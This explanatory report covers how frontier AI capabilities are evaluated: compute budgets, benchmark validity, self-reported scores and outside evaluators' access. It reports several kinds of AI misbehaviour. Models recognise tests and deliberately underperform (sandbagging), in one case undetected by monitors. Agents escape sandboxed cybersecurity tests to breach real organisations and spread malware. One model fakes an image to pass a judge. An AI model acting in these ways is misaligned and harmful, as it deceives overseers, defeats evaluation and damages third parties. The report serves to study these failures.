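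AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, and performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would therefore have seen only failed attempts.

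A cap also distorts time horizons. Tasks that take a skilled person longer generally require more compute from an agent, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget for its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

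Larger token budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Benchmark | Usual maximum | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
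| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for the two coding benchmarks were already large, which left less room for improvement. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, barely changed with over 600 times as many tokens, so its usual budget seems sufficient, at least with this harness. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

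McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. This measures what the model could do for a user who can recognise a correct answer. A hacker can recognise one because an attack either works or doesn't, but a patient asking for a diagnosis usually can't. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

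A large budget for compute during use can't make up for every weakness in a model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off in every release period it examines. It estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much compute during use to match the larger model. A low score across a wide range of budgets is therefore much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low score at a single budget.

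### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a score misleading if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use for *EvalDetectBench*, and asked 12 models which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newer models did better than its older ones. Elicitation also affected the scores, since a fixed set of questions understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model.

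Recognising a test when asked is different from suspecting one unprompted. Researchers usually look for unprompted suspicion in a model's written reasoning, which gives only a lower limit on how often it occurs, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous instructions for robots, models with visible reasoning suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where they controlled a robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

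Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested increased its covert actions, and adding such thoughts reduced them. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This doesn't establish that suspicion caused the difference, because the danger may also be most obvious in the episodes that look most like tests.

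These studies measured how safely models behave, not how capable they are. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully and still do its best on the task. Evaluation awareness makes deliberate underperformance possible, but finding that a model is aware of a test doesn't show that its capability score is too low.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to underperform, told it to, or gave it a reason to. These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so on their own.

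OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when Apollo Research gave it a motive, which was to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was, so this isn't evidence that GPT-5 sandbags in ordinary tests.

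There is much less evidence of spontaneous sandbagging. The newsletter *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 system cards* says that GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally underperformed on tests such as biology trivia without being explicitly told to. Even then, something else in the test may have given the model a reason to underperform.

Anthropic looked for spontaneous sandbagging in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company had a model check a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic assumed that a model that sandbagged would probably mention it in its written reasoning at least some of the time. Thezvi objects that this assumption would fail exactly when it mattered most.

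Evaluators can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the answers themselves. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to detect patients who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Someone who scores 10 almost certainly recognised the right answers and avoided them. But when the small language models in the study were told to underperform, they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, so the method is unlikely to catch them.

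*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding test of methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly using records, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train the models.

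Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Some honest models also improved, so the auditors couldn't use the gains to identify the sandbaggers. This hardly matters for measuring capability, because the higher score is the better estimate whether the original problem was sandbagging or poor elicitation. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that developed sandbagging on its own might be harder to restore than models trained to do it.

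### What a claim of absence requires

An evaluator who claims that a model lacks an ability should first show that skilled people tried hard to bring it out, using good tools, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and some training of the model on similar tasks. Outsiders often can't get such a version or train the model without the developer's help. The evaluator should also read the records of failed runs, since a run that failed because the internet connection didn't work is little evidence about the agent's ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that tests of agents depend on a lot of software, any part of which may have bugs.

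The evaluator should also report scores across a range of compute budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

Human experts should attempt the same tasks, partly to confirm that the tasks can be done. Their results also show how much scores improve with more time or money. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) compares people and agents by plotting both scores against spending, measured in the same units, and assumes that on most current tasks the agent's score levels off sooner. If an agent stops improving at 20% while experts reach 80% with the same money, the agent probably lacks something that the tasks require. If the agent's score is still rising, the comparison is inconclusive.

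Finally, the measured score has to be far enough below the danger level to allow for what the evaluator missed. Suppose a model would be dangerous at 50% on some set of tasks, and scores 20% with 50 million tokens. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 points, an attacker who spends 16 times as much would reach 40%, and a harness that added 10 points would bring the score to 50%. The same 20% would be far more reassuring if the score had stopped rising as the budget grew and further training had barely changed it.

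A score of zero also needs a margin of error. If a system fails all ten of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

### Why absence matters more for safety

A company that wrongly rejects a capable invoice checker loses some savings but can buy another product. The company also controls the setup, so if the system fails with the harness and budget it will use, it doesn't much matter that someone else could make the system work. The company needs the system to succeed nearly every time, so one success in ten attempts would be useless.

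A developer deciding whether to release a model without extra safeguards is in a different position. Other people will choose the prompts, the tools and the budget, and one success in ten may be enough for them. Tokens may get cheaper and harnesses better after the release. The harm from a mistake can also be much larger than the cost of caution:

add safeguards if P(capable) × harm > cost of safeguards

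If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, they are worth adding unless the chance that the model is capable is below 0.1%. A failure on a test with an e of 0.9 lowers a 50% chance to 9%, which is low enough for many purchases but about 90 times the 0.1% threshold. But if the model has already failed much easier tasks, the evaluator may start from a 1% chance, and a failure on the same test then lowers it to about 0.1%.

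OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it strengthened its internal safeguards once it determined that the model might reach the Critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level.

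## Do test scores predict performance in real work?

Checking a test's predictive validity, or how well its scores forecast performance outside the test, requires each system's score and a later measure of its work. The later measure is hard to get. A program can mark thousands of answers overnight, but judging whether a piece of software was worth building takes a skilled reviewer and sometimes months of use. Real work also differs from the test because clients change their minds, files go missing, and a person usually decides what to ask the system and how much of its output to keep. Developers also replace models quickly. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every four months, a trial that takes eight months to report will describe models with a time horizon a quarter that of the best models by then.

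Noise in the measure of real work hides part of any relationship that exists:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If the score has a reliability of 0.98 and the outcome only 0.5, a perfect relationship produces an observed correlation of 0.70.

A score can also predict which system will do better without predicting how well either will do. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a test and complete 15%, 20% and 25% of a company's jobs. The correlation is a perfect 1, but a manager who expected the best model to complete 80% of the jobs would be wrong by 55 points. Predicting the level requires the line that connects the two, which here is

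jobs completed = 0.5 × score − 15

Nobody can work out that line from test scores alone, and it may change with the next generation of models.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified marks code with automatic tests, some of which are defective. In a real open-source project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of its problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged.

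The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human solutions, so their decisions are a noisy measure of quality. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 21%, or 32% after the adjustment.

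The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 human solutions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 82%, which would put the adjusted merge rate between 26% and 38%. Even 38% is 17 points below the test score.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is why test scores and merge rates sometimes improved at different times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 passed them on 60, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus 4's work, because much of the improvement was working code in poor style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more problems than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61, but its code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic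 models'.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style faults. However, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests that they would normally require, which favored the models.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

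### Developers with and without AI

Most programmers use AI as an assistant, so its value to them also depends on how they work with it. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with each of 246 tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR's later update (2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach.

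The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Someone who relied on those scores would probably have expected a speedup and been wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect.

Other developers benefited from a simpler tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments that gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an assistant that only suggested code completions. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, and the less experienced developers gained more. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one is a change in time per task and the other a change in the number of tasks completed. Still, the contrast suggests that the benefit depends heavily on who uses the tool and what work they use it for.

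METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took the original developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

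Holding back tasks that AI would speed up lowers the estimated time saving. If a developer has 12 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for six of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the six faster tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 17%. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

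METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, as rising benchmark scores would suggest. But its trial provides very little evidence on how much more.

### From more code to more software

Company records cover many more developers than a trial can, though without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, which gave the tools an unusually good chance to succeed.

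Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase also reflects other changes at the company. In their preferred estimate, He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers at the company in the same months, and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, although these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

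Because the company had made pull requests the target, developers had a reason to split their work into smaller ones. They don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But human reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews became much more common. Quality did not obviously collapse, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The researchers caution that none of their checks measures what the extra code achieved.

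Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, until it reached users. They matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, interactive agents and agents that work unattended.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
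|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which every stage combines output from the previous stage with human effort. A standard form of such a model is

output = (a × X^−3 + (1 − a) × H^−3)^(−1/3)

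X is what the previous stage produces, H is human effort, and a is the weight on X. The exponent of −3 reflects their estimate that X and H substitute for each other very poorly (an elasticity of 0.25). If a is 0.5 (an invented value) and X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of X raises it by only 26%. If people still have to review the code and decide what to release, a better coding model soon stops helping much.

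Gains in use were smaller still. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared on most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

Some of the measured increase in coding may not come from AI. Developers often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, and commits also rose by 14% after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro and by 23% after they started using Docker, neither of which is an AI tool. The figure for releases covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure also leaves out unattended agents, which cannot release software directly.

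The two studies give different explanations for why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits fell, then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. They conclude that better models were the main cause. He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and could not isolate the effect of any model. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month without a release, they found one as large as those after real releases. Experience and model quality also increased together in the Claude Code group, so the case that better models were the main cause depends on how abruptly output rose.

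Lines of code are an especially poor measure of productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation. Demirer and colleagues' figures give reason to doubt that the new code is as concise, since lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level and pull requests to only 2.5 times.

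### Freelance projects and office tasks

Some newer benchmarks try to measure performance in real work by using paid projects as the test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

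Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agree with each other more than 94% of the time, but chance alone could produce similar agreement. When 97.5% of projects fail, two evaluators who each failed that share at random would agree about 95% of the time.

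The best agent at launch in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the best models could do acceptable work on around a fifth of the projects by autumn 2026.

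Part of this rise comes from better test conditions. Early agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. But an intermediate upgrade to the software and time limit had made little difference. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with it, so a large part of the later rise is probably real.

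GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, gives a very different impression from the Remote Labor Index. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment, to represent digital work in 44 occupations. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of these comparisons. The same model passed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

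The tasks explain much of the difference. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that takes a person about seven hours, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index requires visual and audio work with software that the models operate badly, and it leaves out back-end programming, which they do much better. The standards for judging the work also differ, because an expert may prefer a report that a client would still send back for changes. Both benchmarks supply the necessary files and a complete brief, so neither tests whether a system can find out what a client wants. Brand and Burnham say that, like SWE-bench Verified, each covers a narrow part of the jobs it represents.

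General benchmarks predict a model's rank on GDPval fairly well. In Zhu's data, release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in scores on GDPval and three other economic benchmarks, and an average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. But his GDPval figures came from Artificial Analysis, whose version uses an AI judge to compare models, so they measure which model's work the judge prefers and not how often a client would accept it. Zhu also cites a comparison of ten models in which benchmarks for particular occupations usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general ones did.

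A measure can rank AI models accurately but overstate how well they perform, as happened when the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The center calibrated the judge on older models so that it passed about 3% of their projects, as people had. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figures, though its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and the fake was obvious only to someone who opened the model itself.

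Time horizons also predict performance on freelance work poorly. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. The model completed 4.2% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The median project there takes people 11.5 hours, so METR's estimate would have implied a success rate of about 50%. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its time horizon doesn't seem to apply to a mixture of design, music and video.

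### Research and laboratory work

High scores in programming and science may not mean that agents can do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, the part of the work closest to what coding benchmarks measure. The original researchers then judged the resulting papers and rejected both. GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results on one of the questions.

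Two rejections are too few to establish a rate. If each of the agents' papers had a 78% chance of rejection, both would be rejected 61% of the time, and even at 22% both would be rejected 5% of the time. The original authors may also be stricter than ordinary reviewers about a question they have studied. The two cases do show that an agent can finish the programming and still fail to produce research that specialists accept.

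In biology, the concern is that models might help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Models score highly on written biology tests, but Hong and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain from model assistance on the main outcome of a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks. Written tests measure whether a model knows a procedure. A beginner in the laboratory also has to carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

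The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Assuming two equal groups and a 10% success rate for novices without a model, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if a model's help raised that rate to about 27% or more. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

### How much of the gap comes from people

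Benchmarks have predicted the direction of change in real work better than the level of performance. From 2025 to 2026, scores rose steeply, agents completed far more freelance projects, and programmers probably went from losing time with AI to saving it. This is weak evidence that benchmarks predict real performance, because almost every measure of AI rose over the period. Comparing when scores rose with when real work improved is more informative, and the results are mixed. Developers' output jumped after Opus 4.5 was released, but the earlier upgrade from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised test scores without producing much more code that maintainers would merge.

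If the way people use models caused most of the gap between test scores and real results, models should do much better when they work alone. In the Oxford medical trial, models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 35%. Agents on the Remote Labor Index also work without a user, but even the best fail about four projects in five, so those failures come from the models and their tools. The rejected code in METR's merge study also came from models working alone, but a person might have improved it by asking for revisions.

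In software companies, much of the limit on output seems to come from the organisation around the model. Review was one limit at the company He and colleagues studied, and output kept rising as automated review took over part of the work. Developers also needed time to benefit. Their output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI and 1.99 times after nine months, although the models also improved over that period. A company judging the tools after three months would have measured only about half the gain seen at nine months.

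## Does it matter who runs and reports the test?

A large AI developer has more to lose from a false claim than an obscure developer does, because outsiders will test its model within days of release. That is a good reason to believe that OpenAI or Anthropic got the scores it publishes. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same scores from the product, because even a reputable developer chooses the harness, the number of attempts and the version of the model used in the test.

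Measuring how much self-reporting inflates scores would require comparing developers' figures with outsiders' figures for the same model versions, items and settings. Twenty models could be enough. Suppose a model's results vary from run to run on a third of a benchmark's 500 items, and it passes those half the time. The difference between two honest runs would then have a standard error of about 1.8 points. For the average difference over twenty models, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, small enough to reveal an inflation of one point.

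Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Existing pairs of scores usually differ in more than who ran the test. For example, Dreadnode's Cybench score for Claude Opus 4.6 was lower than Anthropic's, but Dreadnode had set tight limits on time and attempts. These pairs are also a biased sample, because a large gap is more newsworthy than a close match.

### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, it said that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. No other model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but Epoch AI did not disclose this in its paper until the day of the announcement. Until then, the benchmark looked independent because Epoch AI had commissioned the problems from mathematicians and kept nearly all of them secret.

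In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the 25% score was genuine, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

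Epoch AI was also preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. If a model does much worse on those than on the rest, its developer may have misused the other solutions. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small effect. For a model that solves a quarter of FrontierMath, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so leaked solutions would have to raise its score on the other problems by about 13 points before the gap could be clearly distinguished from chance.

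OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in Epoch AI's test it solved about 10% of the problems, roughly 15 points below OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI tested it on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290, so the gap is about four times its standard error, too large for luck to explain. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing time, or that the results differed because the two tests used different versions of the problem set. OpenAI had said in December that its result came from aggressive computing settings. After the release, one of its staff explained that the public version of o3 was better suited to everyday use and faster answers. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, confirmed that the released model was different. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) noted that OpenAI's December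 results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's.

None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have lied or trained on the problems. The 25% appears to be a real result from a system that customers never received. OpenAI's access still gave it an advantage over its rivals, though the size of that advantage is unknown. A team that has read the solutions can learn which topics and methods are most common and choose its training material to match, without training on the problems themselves.

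A developer can also put an accurate figure in its most reassuring form. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

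### Competence

An outside evaluator's clean report is reassuring only if the evaluator would have reported a problem had there been one:

P(reports a problem | problem exists) = access × competence × independence

A problem is reported only if the evaluator sees the evidence (access), recognises the problem (competence) and publishes the finding (independence). If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that a problem is reported is 51%. A reader who initially thought a problem 50% likely would still think it 33% likely after a clean report, assuming that the evaluator never raises false alarms. If the company blocks most unfavourable findings, so that the chance of publication falls to 20%, that 33% rises to 47%, and a clean report is almost worthless however skilled the evaluators are.

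Expertise does not guarantee a sound test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the faulty tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so two of the most experienced companies in the field had failed to contain their own tests.

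A failure of this kind affects the score as well as the victims. A model that attacks a live company faces different defences from the ones the evaluator built, and a model with an unintended internet connection can look up solutions. Evaluators who didn't know about the connection probably wouldn't have accounted for either.

Outside organisations can have security incidents too. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations in August and found no evidence so far that its agents had hacked anyone. It also reported that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and that attackers probed its public systems in May, in one case through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near misses. An evaluator that holds unreleased models and company secrets needs good security, and developers can cite any weakness as a reason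 to limit what they share with it.

Lack of time also limits how well investigators can do their work. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents involved in the attack had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 4,000 for each researcher's day on site. The team therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement its report describes as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that these analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigators disclosed this, so readers know to trust the main events in the report more than its finer details.

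A model may behave differently depending on who is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. When the person asking seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but they are a reason to have outsiders repeat a developer's tests, particularly tests of how safely a model behaves.

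### Access

Until recently, an outside evaluator typically received a finished model shortly before release, with a few weeks to test it and little information about how the developer had made it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, however, four companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. Each company then approved which of its confidential information METR could disclose.

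In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and ask staff why they made a decision, which evaluators given only the finished model cannot do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most. In his view, even a million documents are useless if nobody can tell the auditor what they mean.

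Anthropic has since divided outside evaluators' access into three levels, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove some details. The highest level adds access like an employee's, and only METR has it.

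OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four organisations. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. The terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | Scale | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
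|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Material for that review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Its findings, subject to redactions and a special rule for interviews |
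| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Findings about released models only, subject to redactions |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

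Excluding model architecture may matter little if METR only wants to know whether a model misbehaves. It matters more if METR wants to judge how fast Anthropic's models will improve, because a new design could be one of the main causes of improvement. Likewise, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Internal agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the public report will leave out the kind of system that caused the most alarm. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

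Interviews are another weak point. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research may publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. OpenAI also decides which employees the evaluators may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would discourage most people from raising a concern in private.

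Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces an NPR report). Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

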